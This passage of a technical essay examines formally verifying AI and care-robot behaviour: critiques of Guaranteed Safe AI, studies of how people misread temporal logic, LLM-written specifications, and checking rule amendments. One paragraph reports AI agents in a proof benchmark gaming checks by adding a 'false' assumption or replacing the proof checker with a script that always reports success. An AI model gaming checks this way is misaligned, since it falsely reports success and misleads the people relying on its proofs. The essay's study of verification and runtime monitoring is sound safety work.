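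Dickson also thinks that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking DNA sequences for harmful uses before a machine synthesises them. But Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the paper's co-authors, argues that the model needs to be sound, not exact. A claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the exact temperature. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to rule out that any of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test doesn't require simulating a body, though it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

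This is a good answer to the demand for exact simulation, but somebody still has to show that the simplified model leaves out no route to harm. For example, a test of how viruses enter cells does not cover another route Dickson mentions, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into human DNA.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes this point more generally in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The talk argues that the three components only move the problem, because the developer then has to convince people that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking what could go wrong. A world model also can't include things nobody has discovered yet. For example, biologists recently found RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into unexpected shapes, and they have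 little idea what it does.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. If nobody can build a world model good enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either. This is a fair defence of world models against rival methods, but the assumptions may still be false.

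The co-author's reply also quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who holds that safety in an open world cannot be proved because nobody can perfectly quantify what they do not know. The co-author proposes checking a more modest property, that a simpler backup controller can always still bring the system to safety. The verifier then has to look only a couple of steps ahead. This check could have prevented the care robot's late call in the earlier counterexample. The robot would not have started fetching the ingredients, because a fall on the way would have left it unable to call within four minutes. But the check still relies on a model to decide what the backup can handle, so Dietterich's objection applies here too.

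The two sides disagree less about scope than it first appears. The co-author says the approach suits areas with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains, and is less suitable for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. By that standard, a home care robot is a poor candidate, although the original paper lists household robots among its examples. The paper's specification for them includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans" but has no formula for harm.

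### Where this work stands

World models are still the bottleneck. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, but notes that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build. Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models* that predicting well is not enough, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people can analyse formally, and that the agents correct these models as they go. Only parts of this approach exist so far.

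The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped choosing a team to develop the AI capabilities for the full workflow because frontier models were improving so quickly that it expected many of these capabilities to arrive anyway. The objections about world models were not the stated reason. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes a narrower focus on mathematical tools and cybersecurity. Even so, cybersecurity is a more promising area for proofs than most, because much of the relevant world is software.

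*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies on the formal verification of plans made by language-model agents. Monitoring agents while they run is the most mature method and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but it gives guarantees for only one or a few steps ahead.

### Working with assumptions that may fail

Restricting the setting keeps the list of exceptions short and also lets the designers make weaker assumptions. For example, they might allow the robot only in homes with two independent phone connections and a carbon monoxide alarm. They would then have to check that each home still meets these conditions, since a user may cancel a phone contract or take the battery out of the alarm.

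The robot should then monitor the remaining assumptions and have a planned response when one fails. For example:

| Assumption | How the robot checks it | What it does if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The phone network works | It tests the connection every minute | Switches to the second connection and warns the user |
| An operator answers | It waits one minute for an answer | Calls the next number on a list |
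| The fall sensor works | It compares the sensor with its camera | Asks a carer to visit and checks on the user more often |

Switching the robot off is rarely a safe response. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which need a trustworthy backup that can bring them to a safe state. Blocking unsafe actions may not be enough either. In one study covered by *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, intercepting most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably result in the agent completing the task safely.

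A monitor can also look for signs that the model is wrong by comparing what the robot observes with the traces the model allows. If the robot observes the user in the kitchen at one step and in a locked bedroom at the next, something is missing from the model or a sensor is faulty. But this works only if the event missing from the model changes something the robot measures. A user who is unconscious from carbon monoxide looks the same to the robot as a user taking a nap, so the monitor would detect nothing.

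*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) recommends that verification reports list what nobody has verified, and that engineers revise their assumptions after incidents. The first report on the robot might list "gas leaks" only if somebody had thought of them. After an incident, the designers could add the missing proposition and check the rules again.

The planned responses need their own formulas. For example, the designers might require the robot to sound its siren within a minute of a fall if both phone connections fail. Suppose the robot detects the failure in nine of the ten falls that the original proof did not cover. If the designers have proved the siren formula for detected failures, they also have a guarantee for those nine falls. This guarantee is weaker, because a siren helps only if somebody hears it and comes.

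## Checking that the formula says what was meant

Designers can write down every assumption, get a result of "holds" and still have checked the wrong formula. Suppose they want the robot to call within four minutes whenever a person on the floor does not respond, and they write (floor ∧ ¬responds) → F≤4 calling. They have forgotten the G at the front, so the formula applies only to the first state. If nobody is on the floor when the model starts, the formula is true even of a robot that never calls anyone. A colleague who reads the formula might notice the mistake, but experiments suggest that the designers should not count on it.

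### How well people understand temporal logic

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL with time limits and numerical quantities. The participant had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game, some such plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

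The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did no better when they read the specifications in English or as decision trees, so unfamiliar symbols don't fully explain the low scores.

The participants tended to approve specifications. They were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, perhaps because they stopped looking once they found one winning plan. For a care robot, wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one.

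People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who called themselves familiar with the field were very confident in their answers, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The group was small, and experts rarely check specifications by hand. But Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

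A follow-up paper, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested active learning, in which people work through problems themselves. It reports an average accuracy of 65%, with no significant difference between participants who had active learning, those who also received feedback, and those who had neither.

Writing formulas seems to be harder than reading them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, gave three kinds of LTL question to 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who had met LTL before, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud. The error rates were:

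| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

(The first row includes only errors that the researchers could link to a particular misunderstanding.)

The most common mistake people made when writing formulas was leaving out an "always", as in the robot example. Many also forgot, when reading formulas, that φ U ψ requires ψ to happen.

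One of the questions was to write a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state, but not necessarily the first". Several people answered F(red ∧ X G ¬red). This formula is true even if the light flashes ten times before it goes off for good, because the last flash is a red state with no red after it. A correct answer is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which also rules out any earlier flash. Twelve of the 57 students, three of the 11 and two formal methods researchers read F as "the first time". A designer who makes the same mistake and wants the robot to announce dinner exactly once could approve a formula that lets it announce dinner repeatedly.

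*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extended the research to a version of LTL for traces that end. Designers need to know which version their tool uses, because the same formula can mean different things in each. On an infinite trace, G F quiet means that quiet moments recur forever, but on a finite trace it means only that the last state is quiet.

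### Translation by machine

A language model can also write the formula. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) tested four compact models that can run on local computers. Its tool shows the model similar worked examples, restricts its output to valid LTL and returns any syntax errors for correction. With the tool, the best model translated 79% of 70 requirements correctly, compared with 69% without it. About 97% of the model's formulas were well formed, so a syntax check would have caught few of the wrong ones.

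On a harder set of 36 sentences, the best model scored 75%, but the tool's stored examples included close matches for 15 of those sentences, and without them the score fell to 50%. Codex, an older OpenAI model, had scored 44% on the same sentences on its first attempt and 86% when a person helped correct its translations.

Evidence about stronger models comes from harder tasks in other formal languages. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write formal specifications for 500 real software problems, given only the problem report and the existing code. A panel of AI auditors accepted 56% of them. Most of the rejected specifications left out part of the behaviour the report required. The auditors could be wrong too, and the result does not show how well the model would translate a single sentence into LTL.

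### One sentence, several formulas

Some of the answers counted as errors are reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. When Andresel and colleagues accepted plausible alternatives to the official answers, the score rose from 50% to 64%. They give the example "every request is followed by a grant", which could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at any later step.

"When the user falls, the robot calls for help" has a similar problem. The table compares three formulas for it on two traces:

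| Formula | The robot is on the phone about smoke when the user falls, and never calls again | The robot makes its only call three minutes after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| G(falls → F calling) | True | True |
| G(falls → X calling) | False | False |
| G(falls → X F calling) | False | True |

The first formula counts a call that was already in progress, although the operator may know nothing about the fall.

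The grammar of a goal can also be ambiguous. If the robot must alert a carer "whenever the phone and the siren do not work", it might have to do so when either fails, or only when both do. Andresel and colleagues found that their tool's interpretation of a sentence with this structure depended on whether its stored examples included a similar one. Logic cannot determine which reading is right, so the designers have to ask the people whose goal it is.

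### Showing people example traces

The first check is to generate traces that satisfy the formula and traces that violate it, then turn them into short stories for the user, the nurse and the family. For the formula without the G, one story might be: "The user is well in the morning. In the afternoon she falls and does not respond. The robot never calls." The formula is true on this trace, but anyone who wants the robot to protect her will object.

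It is best to ask people whether a story is acceptable without telling them whether the formula is true of it, since people tend to approve what they see. The most useful stories are those of which some plausible formulas are true and others are false.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a program that automates the search for such traces. The program lists the formulas up to a certain size that agree with all the user's answers so far. It picks two, finds a trace on which they differ, and asks the user whether that trace is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one formula.

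In one example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. One candidate formula requires a delivery some time after every pickup, and another also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. The program shows the user a trace with two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects the trace, which eliminates the first formula. The program finds the intended formula after 16 answers from the user, or 20 without a hint in ordinary language.

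Across 36 test formulas, the program always found the right one when it compared all the candidates. After ten initial traces, it needed fewer than seven more answers on average. But the "user" was a simulation that already had the correct formula, so the test didn't account for people getting tired, changing their minds or finding a case hard to judge.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a study of 15 professional developers in which a tool called TiCoder showed them inputs and outputs on which candidate programs disagreed. The share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short programs, but it suggests that concrete cases help.

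People can read example traces to find missing operators, misread sentences and exceptions they recognise only when they see them. This check misses problems that appear in none of the traces and problems that depend on a distinction the model lacks, such as the one between a nap and carbon monoxide poisoning.

### Testing for vacuity

The second check is for formulas that hold vacuously, meaning only because their "if" part never happens. To test G((floor ∧ ¬responds) → F≤4 calling), the designers replace F≤4 calling with "false" and run the checker again. The new formula means that nobody ever lies on the floor without responding. If it also holds, the first result was vacuous. If it fails, the counterexample is a trace with an unresponsive person on the floor, and the designers can look at what the robot does there.

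This test catches assumptions that exclude the people the formula was meant to protect, and models in which nobody can fall. It also catches the missing G if nobody starts on the floor. However, vacuity is not always a mistake. G(late → siren) is vacuously true of a robot that is never late, and the designers want the robot never to be late.

A formula can pass a vacuity test and still be wrong. F(red ∧ X G ¬red) is not vacuous, but it does not mean "exactly once". The test also does not detect formulas that are too weak. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and to appear only once. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification would pass a vacuity test on a correct program, because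 a correct program often returns some elements.

### Breaking things on purpose

The third check is to change the output, the model or the formula and see whether the verdict changes. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]. If the designers delete the 3 from this result, it still satisfies Lahiri's example specification, so the specification is too weak. They can fix it by requiring that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

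For the robot, the designers could disconnect the phone in the model or delay every call until the fifth minute. Either change should make the formula about unresponsive users fail. If they made the robot hang up after one second, the formula would still hold, because it requires a call but not an answer. The designers might then replace "calling" with "reached".

They can change the formula too. If it still holds with a deadline of three minutes instead of four, the design may have a minute to spare, or the model's timer may be wrong.

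When building their reference specifications, Ma and colleagues test them on both faulty and correct programs. Each specification must reject the original faulty program and most versions of the corrected program with a single operator changed. They include correct programs because a specification that rejects everything would also catch every fault.

These tests are good at finding requirements that are too loose, but someone has to think of the right fault to introduce. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the specifications, about 4% of them accepted a faulty version of the functions they covered, while about 42% failed to cover all the behaviour the task required. Changing the covered functions one operator at a time would not reveal what was missing. Similarly, no change to the robot's calling behaviour would show the designers that they had forgotten to write a formula about privacy.

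### Formalising the goal twice

The fourth check is to have two people write the formula separately from the same description. A program then searches for a trace on which the two formulas differ. This catches mistakes by either person, and it can show that the description is ambiguous. The designers can take the trace to the nurse or the user and ask whether it should be allowed.

Even if the formulas agree, both people may have made the same mistake. Twelve of the students in the LTL study misread "eventually" in the same way, so two of them could easily have written the same wrong formula. Two people who start from a description that omits unconscious users will probably both leave them out.

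*SPECGUARD* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) applies this check to programming tasks in which the tests may contradict the description. One AI agent formalises the description without seeing the tests, while another formalises the tests. The system then tries to prove that no program can satisfy both. In an experiment with deliberately corrupted tests, it detected up to 73% of the conflicts, depending on the model, and proved up to 51%.

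The proofs show only that the two formalisations conflict. In a manual check of 60 cases, the formalisations were faithful to the original task in 52. The other eight had also passed the proof checker. The same language model did both translations in each run, so both could contain the same misreading.

### When every proof passes

Tobias Philipp had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that the software passed all 49,280 of its proof checks but still contained real defects.

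One mistake was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. A routine packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct for the smallest version but wrong for the larger ones. Philipp found the mistake with known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published correct results. The tests failed only for the larger versions.

Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. The FrodoKEM proofs covered only run-time errors such as overflow, so the main fault in the specification was that it did not require the encoded message to match the standard.

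Another agent swapped two inputs when calculating the keys for a secure connection. The proofs passed and the connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed when the program was used with OpenSSH, a widely used program written by other people. If the agent had written both ends, they would have calculated the same wrong keys and decrypted each other's messages without error.

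The robot's designers have no published answers to check the formula against, but they could compare its results with judgements nurses have already made about real incidents. They should include incidents from homes and users unlike those they had in mind when they wrote the formula. Otherwise, their check may be as limited as testing only the smallest version.

### Cheaper proofs and better specifications

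AI systems can now produce many of the proofs. *TLAPS-BENCH* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 70 difficult properties of 12 systems and protocols, including databases and computer memory. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, proved 31 of the properties (44%) in at least one of three attempts. The attempts cost $329 in total, or about $11 for each property proved.

Some agents cheated. One added an assumption equivalent to "false", from which anything can be proved, and another replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The benchmark blocks both tricks by fixing the specification and rechecking each proof on a clean system. But these safeguards can't detect a specification that states the wrong property.

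While preparing the tasks, Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in the specifications. Engineers had already model-checked most of these specifications heavily. One specification of the MongoDB database let a transaction read from two routers at different points in time, which the engineers had missed because their model contained only one router. Trying to prove a property can therefore expose errors in the model, but it may not reveal that the goal itself is wrong.

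Lahiri argues that specifications are now the main bottleneck for reliable AI-written software, and the experiment by Ma and colleagues supports this. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85% of the software problems without a formal specification and about 95% when it received a correct one. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one. Proofs can still be a bottleneck for complicated systems, since the best AI model failed on more than half of the properties in TLAPS-Bench. For a small system model like the care robot's, a model checker already does the proving, so most of the remaining work is getting the formula and the model right.

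### Comparing a formula with an intention

Suppose the designers want to prove that their formula φ matches what the nurse meant. A program can compare φ only with another formula, so they write her intention as a second formula, ψ, and prove that the two are equivalent. They then need to know whether ψ matches what she meant, and a third formula would raise the same question. At some point, somebody has to judge informally whether a formula or a trace is right.

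Ma and colleagues accept this limit for their own benchmark, saying that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language. Lahiri similarly holds that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, and that automated tests are substitutes for asking the user.

Some formulas still deserve more trust than others. The nurse may be unable to judge a formula that covers infinitely many traces, but she can say whether the robot should have called her on a particular evening. If her answer differs from the formula's result, the designers know that something needs correcting. If her answers match the formula's results on fifty cases chosen to tell the plausible formulas apart, most of the likely mistakes would have shown up.

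Informal evidence is also stronger when it comes from people who would make different mistakes from the designers. For example, a nurse who has never seen LTL cannot share a designer's misreading of the operator F. But nurses can be wrong about what users want, so the designers should ask users as well.

Sometimes there is no settled intention to compare the formula with. The nurse may think the robot should call after every fall, while the user wants to decide for herself. No formula can match both views, so somebody has to choose between them before the designers can say whether their formula is right.

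## Checking the goal again after the rules are amended

Even with a formula they trust, designers sometimes amend the rules, perhaps because a check fails, a user complains or the law changes. Calinescu and colleagues, for example, changed R3 to correct two faults they had found in the care robot's rules. Designers have to check the goal again after each amendment because a result of "holds" applies only to the rule set they checked.

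### Two faults in R3

R2 and R3 can conflict. Suppose a user falls at 12:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01. R2 requires a call by 12:03, but R3 forbids any call until 12:04, so the robot breaks one of the rules whatever it does.

Suppose the alarm goes off *a* minutes after the fall. R2 requires a call between minute *a* and minute *a* + 2, and R3 forbids calls until minute 4. The rules conflict if *a* + 2 is less than 4, that is, if the alarm goes off less than two minutes after the fall. If it goes off later, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call in time. At exactly two minutes, the rules conflict only if the ban includes its last moment. This calculation uses the four-minute ban in the paper's table. The paper's discussion gives three minutes instead, in which case the rules would conflict only if the alarm went off less than one minute after the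 fall.

The second fault can leave an unconscious user without help, because R3 treats silence as a refusal. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot can never call for help when the user is unresponsive. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since the robot may call once the ban on calling lapses, although no rule requires it to.

### The amended rule

The new rule, R3′, shortens the ban to one minute and limits the exception to users who are responsive and do not assent. This requires a new measure, userResponsive. The robot could obtain it, for example, by asking "Are you okay?" and using a perception system to check for an answer.

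| Person on the floor | R3 | R3′ |
|---|---|---|
| Assents | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responsive, does not assent | No call for 4 minutes, then no requirement | No call for 1 minute, then no requirement |
| Unresponsive | No call for 4 minutes, then no requirement | Call within 4 minutes |

R3′ removes the second fault because the exception no longer applies to unresponsive users. It also removes the conflict in the example. If the alarm goes off after the fall, R2's deadline is more than two minutes after the fall. The ban ends one minute after the fall, so the robot has at least a minute in which a call satisfies both rules.

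However, the rules can still conflict if the alarm goes off before the user falls. Suppose the alarm goes off at 12:00, and the robot has not yet called when the user falls at 12:01:30 and refuses help. R2 requires a call by 12:02, but R3′ forbids one until 12:02:30. The same conflict occurs whenever a user who refuses help falls between one and two minutes after the alarm and the robot has not called.

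Getir Yaman and colleagues give an example with the same structure. A firefighting drone must go home within a minute of its battery becoming critical, and must not go home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. Their checker returns a trace in which the drone sounds its alarm 13 seconds after the battery becomes critical. When the minute runs out 47 seconds later, the first rule requires the drone to go home while the second still forbids it. Running the same check on R2 and R3′ should therefore reveal the remaining conflict.

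R3′ does not let a smoke alarm override the ban. Calinescu and colleagues include that priority in their description of the robot's software, and it would settle the matter. In the same description, the software blocks calls unless the user assents, with no mention of responsiveness. An engineer who worked from that sentence instead of the rule would reintroduce the second fault.

### Checks on a rule set

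LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool by Feng and colleagues, checks a whole rule set at once. It translates the rules into logical formulas and searches for particular kinds of trace:

| Problem | What the tool searches for | The problem exists if the search |
|---|---|---|
| A rule always leads to a breach when triggered | A trace that triggers the rule and breaks no rule | Fails |
| A rule is redundant | A trace that breaks this rule and obeys all the others | Fails |
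| The rules are over-restrictive | A trace that obeys all the rules and contains a behaviour the designers want | Fails |
| The rules are insufficient | A trace that obeys all the rules and contains a behaviour the designers want to prevent | Succeeds |
| The rules conflict in some situations | A history with no breach so far, after which every continuation breaks a rule | Succeeds |

The conflict between R2 and R3 is of the last kind. The tool looks for such conflicts by checking whether a duty's remaining time lies entirely within a ban. It can miss less direct conflicts, so the absence of a warning does not prove that there are no conflicts.

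A redundant rule can become necessary after a later amendment, so it may not be safe to delete. In an example by Feng and colleagues, a robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request from a dressed user. Two other rules require it to signal as soon as it receives such a request and to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal, so the first rule is redundant. If the designers delete it and later change the 20 minutes to 40, they lose the 30-minute limit and may not notice.

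The checks for over-restriction and insufficiency work only if the designers write down the behaviours they care about. In the tool, these are "facts", and a fact that describes an unwanted behaviour is a "concern". For the robot, the concern could be that a person is unresponsive on the floor and the robot does not call within four minutes. R3 allows this behaviour, but R3′ does not.

The corresponding test for over-restriction checks whether the rules allow a call within four minutes for an unresponsive person. R3 passes this test because the tool has no information that unresponsive people cannot assent, so it can find a trace in which the user is unresponsive, assents and gets a call. The fault appears only after the designers add "and does not assent" to the fact.

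Feng and colleagues tested the tool on 233 rules for nine systems, including the care robot and a drone that treats tree diseases. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, wrote the rules and reviewed them by hand first. The tool took less than a minute per system. It found 20 conflicts, eight redundant rules, two cases of over-restriction and 38 of insufficiency that the writers accepted as real. They dismissed six other warnings about insufficiency. (The real problems add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62.)

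This is good evidence that the tool finds problems people miss, although the rule writers co-authored the paper and the study had no control group. More than half of the real problems were insufficiencies, which the tool could find only because somebody had thought of the concern.

About 60% of the repairs added a rule. A new rule can conflict with the old ones, so designers need to rerun the checks after each repair.

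Later versions of the tool make its results easier to use. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) removed irrelevant measurements from the tool's explanations and, for each concern, listed the rules that mention the same events. Four people tried both versions and worked faster with the new one. The list was useful with three rules but less so with nine.

Language models can also suggest repairs. Kleijwegt, Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, gave two small groups of experts 25 minutes to repair a set of faulty rules. Each group resolved all four problems with the model's help and two without it. But a repair counted as successful if the rules then passed the consistency checks. Deleting R2 would also end its conflict with R3, so passing them does not show whether the repaired rules still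 achieve the goal.

### Checking the design as well as the rules

A robot can still break rules that are consistent with each other. The earlier counterexample, in which the robot called five minutes after a fall, came from checking a design against the original R3. The user in that trace assents, so R3′ also requires a call within four minutes, and the same design violates it.

A design can also contain requirements that are missing from the rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues checked a robot that helps people dress. One rule requires the robot to call support after a fall if the user assents, but sets no deadline. Another gives the user two minutes to agree to a second attempt when dressing is abandoned, and the robot may call support only after that. These two rules do not conflict, but an engineer had added a requirement to complete the call within one minute of a fall. The checker found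 a trace in which the user falls, the robot starts to call support, and somebody then abandons the dressing. The second rule then forbids the call for two minutes, so the robot cannot obey it and also meet the engineer's deadline.

R3′ also requires the design to test for responsiveness, because Getir Yaman and colleagues define a design as compliant with a rule only if it reads every measure the rule uses. A design that passed the check against R3 without this test therefore cannot pass against R3′.

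Timing is a harder problem because the rule language evaluates an exception's conditions immediately after the trigger, before the robot has time to ask a question and wait for an answer. At that point, userResponsive can have only a default value. If the default is "responsive", the exception applies to an unconscious user who has not assented. If it is "unresponsive", the robot must call within four minutes even if the user answers ten seconds later and refuses. The designers could avoid this by requiring the robot to finish its questions within, say, 30 seconds of a fall, and triggering R3′ when the questions end.

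### What the amended rule leaves open

Under R3′, the robot may call 61 seconds after a user refuses help, whereas R3 made it wait four minutes. The designers shortened the ban because of a conflict involving smoke alarms, but the change gives users less protection after every fall, including falls in homes with no smoke.

Other amendments would give up less. For the dressing robot, Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest treating calls about falls and calls about dressing as different events. The care robot's designers could similarly separate calls about fires from calls about falls, so that R3 would ban only those about falls. Or they could keep one kind of call and lift the ban if the smoke alarm is already sounding when the user falls.

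| Amendment | If the alarm follows the fall | If the alarm comes first | Time for which the robot respects a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute ban (R3′) | No conflict | Possible conflict | 1 minute |
| Four-minute ban, lifted if the alarm is already sounding | Possible conflict | No conflict | 4 minutes, or none if the alarm is sounding |
| Separate calls for fires and falls | No conflict | No conflict | 4 minutes |

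Separate calls look best in this comparison, but firefighters need to know that somebody is lying on the floor. The designers would have to decide how much a call about a fire may reveal.

R3′ also has a weakness that none of the checks would reveal. An exception replaces the duty to call instead of postponing it. If the robot mistakes a groan or a voice on the television for an answer, it classifies an unconscious user as responsive and not assenting. The rule then forbids a call for one minute and never requires one afterwards.

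Suppose the robot makes this mistake with 3% of unconscious users. Out of 200 falls involving an unconscious user, R3′ would not require a call in six. The formula "if a person on the floor is not userResponsive, the robot calls within four minutes" can still be true, because its "if" part is false in those six cases.

The opposite mistake leads to a call that a conscious user has refused. Making the classifier slower to report "responsive" reduces missed calls but increases unwanted ones, so somebody has to decide how many unwanted calls are acceptable to avoid a missed one.

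"Responsive" is vague as well as hard to detect. A user may open their eyes without speaking, or say "no" while too confused to understand the question. The designers could use the sufficient version of the term in the exception, so that it removes the system's duty to call only when the user is clearly responsive. The system might then make an unwanted call for a deaf user who does not hear the question, but it would be less likely to leave an unconscious user without a call.

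If R3′ were triggered again every minute while the person remained on the floor, one wrong classification would matter much less, because the next check could restore the duty to call. But each new refusal would start another one-minute ban. If a user kept refusing, the ban would be continuous, and the robot could not obey R2 when the smoke alarm went off. This repair would bring back the first fault unless the designers also separated the two kinds of call.

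### Comparing the old and new rules

Dell'Anna and colleagues classify amendments by comparing the traces that break the old rules with those that break the new ones. A relaxation removes some violations and adds none, while a strengthening adds some and removes none. They call any other change an alteration. A goal that holds on every rule-abiding trace still holds after a strengthening, but a desirable outcome may become impossible to reach without breaking a rule.

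R3′ is an alteration. Shortening the ban is a relaxation, since fewer calls break the rule, but R3′ also makes it a violation not to call for an unresponsive user. The designers therefore cannot assume that any earlier result about the rules still holds.

This classification leaves out sanctions, which can matter just as much. Dell'Anna and colleagues return to the 10-kilometre road where obeying a 15 km/h limit rules out finishing in 35 minutes. Suppose the designers keep the limit but cut the fine from €10,000 to €5. The same trips still count as violations, but more drivers will speed, and more will arrive on time. A check that assumes everyone obeys would give the same result before and after the change.

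Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2013), in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, offer a way to include sanctions. They keep one model of what the agents are physically able to do and apply each rule set to it. Some rules remove forbidden traces from the model, as a barrier would. Others leave the traces in place and mark each violation with a sanction. Designers can then check two kinds of property:

- An agent can still reach a good outcome with no sanctions, or with at most a specified number. For example, a driver can finish within 35 minutes without a fine.
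- An agent cannot reach a bad outcome without incurring more than a specified number of sanctions. For example, nobody can drive at 100 km/h past a school without at least two fines.

The checker can recheck both properties on the same model after an amendment. This can take a long time in the worst case, partly because determining whether an agent has broken a rule requires information about how it reached a state. The second property guarantees only that speeding past the school has a price, so a driver willing to pay two fines can still do it.

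The method covers everything the agents are able to do, so its results depend on the list of possible actions, not on the agents' habits. If drivers start using an app that warns them about speed cameras, for example, the designers have to change the model as well as the rules.

### A procedure for any amendment

Designers can use the following steps for any amendment. The examples are from R3′.

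1. **Find the terms that are new or have changed meaning.** "Not humanAssents" no longer activates the exception by itself. If another rule or a monthly report uses it to count refusals, it will still count unconscious users. If the designers separate the two kinds of call, they also have to decide which kind "calling" means in each formula.

2. **Run the rule-set and design checks again.** They should include both orders of events, such as an alarm before a fall and a fall before an alarm. Each new exception also needs its own concern, because the tool cannot guess what might go wrong with it.

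3. **Repeat the vacuity test on every formula.** Suppose one formula requires the robot to stay beside the user if a ban on calling is still in force three minutes after a fall. Under R3, this applies for the last minute of the ban. Under R3′, the ban never lasts that long, so the formula is true even of a robot that leaves at once.

4. **Decide what happens to duties that are already running.** If the robot receives R3′ two minutes into a four-minute ban, the designers have to specify whether the old ban continues. Silva Junior and colleagues found a similar problem in a system of health sensors. A patient who had agreed to full monitoring switched to partial monitoring while the system was tracking them outdoors. One rule required the tracking to continue and another required it to stop.

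5. **Ask who will behave differently.** Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that drivers may speed up as soon as they leave a road with a 50 km/h limit, which could defeat the aim of keeping the neighbourhood quiet. A user who learns that the robot may call a minute after a refusal might try to stand up too quickly. Carers might visit less often because they expect the robot to notice an unconscious user. The designers should list such expectations in W and compare them with what happens after the change.

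6. **Check whether the goal has become weaker.** The designers should first run the old formulas without changing them. "If a responsive user refuses help, the robot does not call for four minutes" follows from R3 but not from R3′. Replacing "four minutes" with "one minute" makes the check pass, but it also changes what the designers are promising the user. Silva Junior and colleagues propose recording the value behind each rule, which would show here that the shorter ban affects autonomy.

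The redundancy check can help with the last step. If the designers temporarily add the old R3 to the new rule set and check whether it is redundant, the tool searches for a trace that the new rules allow and R3 forbids. It might return a trace in which a user refuses help, there is no smoke, and the robot calls after 90 seconds. Adding R3′ to the old rule set instead finds traces that the old rules allow and R3′ forbids, such as one in which the user is unconscious and the robot never calls. The designers amended R3 to rule out this second trace, but they should show the first to users before accepting the amendment.

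## What a successful verification entitles one to believe

Suppose the designers have adopted R3′, repeated the checks and received "holds" for the formula about unresponsive users, G((floor ∧ ¬responds) → F≤4 calling). They would like to tell a user's family that she will get help if she falls and loses consciousness. What they have proved is narrower:

*On every trace of this model that obeys the amended rule set and makes the stated assumptions true, the robot calls within four minutes whenever a person on the floor does not respond.*

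In symbols, this is M, N, A ⊨ φ, where M is the model, N the rule set, A the assumptions and φ the formula. Changing any of the four gives a different statement. To reach the conclusion the family cares about, the designers need five further premises:

| Premise | For the robot | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is sound | The checker returns "holds" only if the formula is true of the model | The checker crashes, and a script reports the crash as success |
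| The model fits the system | Everything the real robot can do corresponds to a trace of the model | The robot sometimes restarts, which takes six minutes, and the model has no restarts |
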